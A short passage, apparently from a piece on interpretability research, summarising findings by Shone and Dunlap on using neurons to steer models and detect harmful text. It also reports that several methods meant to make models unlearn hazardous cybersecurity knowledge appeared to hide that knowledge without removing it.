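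Success at changing a model's behaviour is limited evidence too. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the training methods tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.
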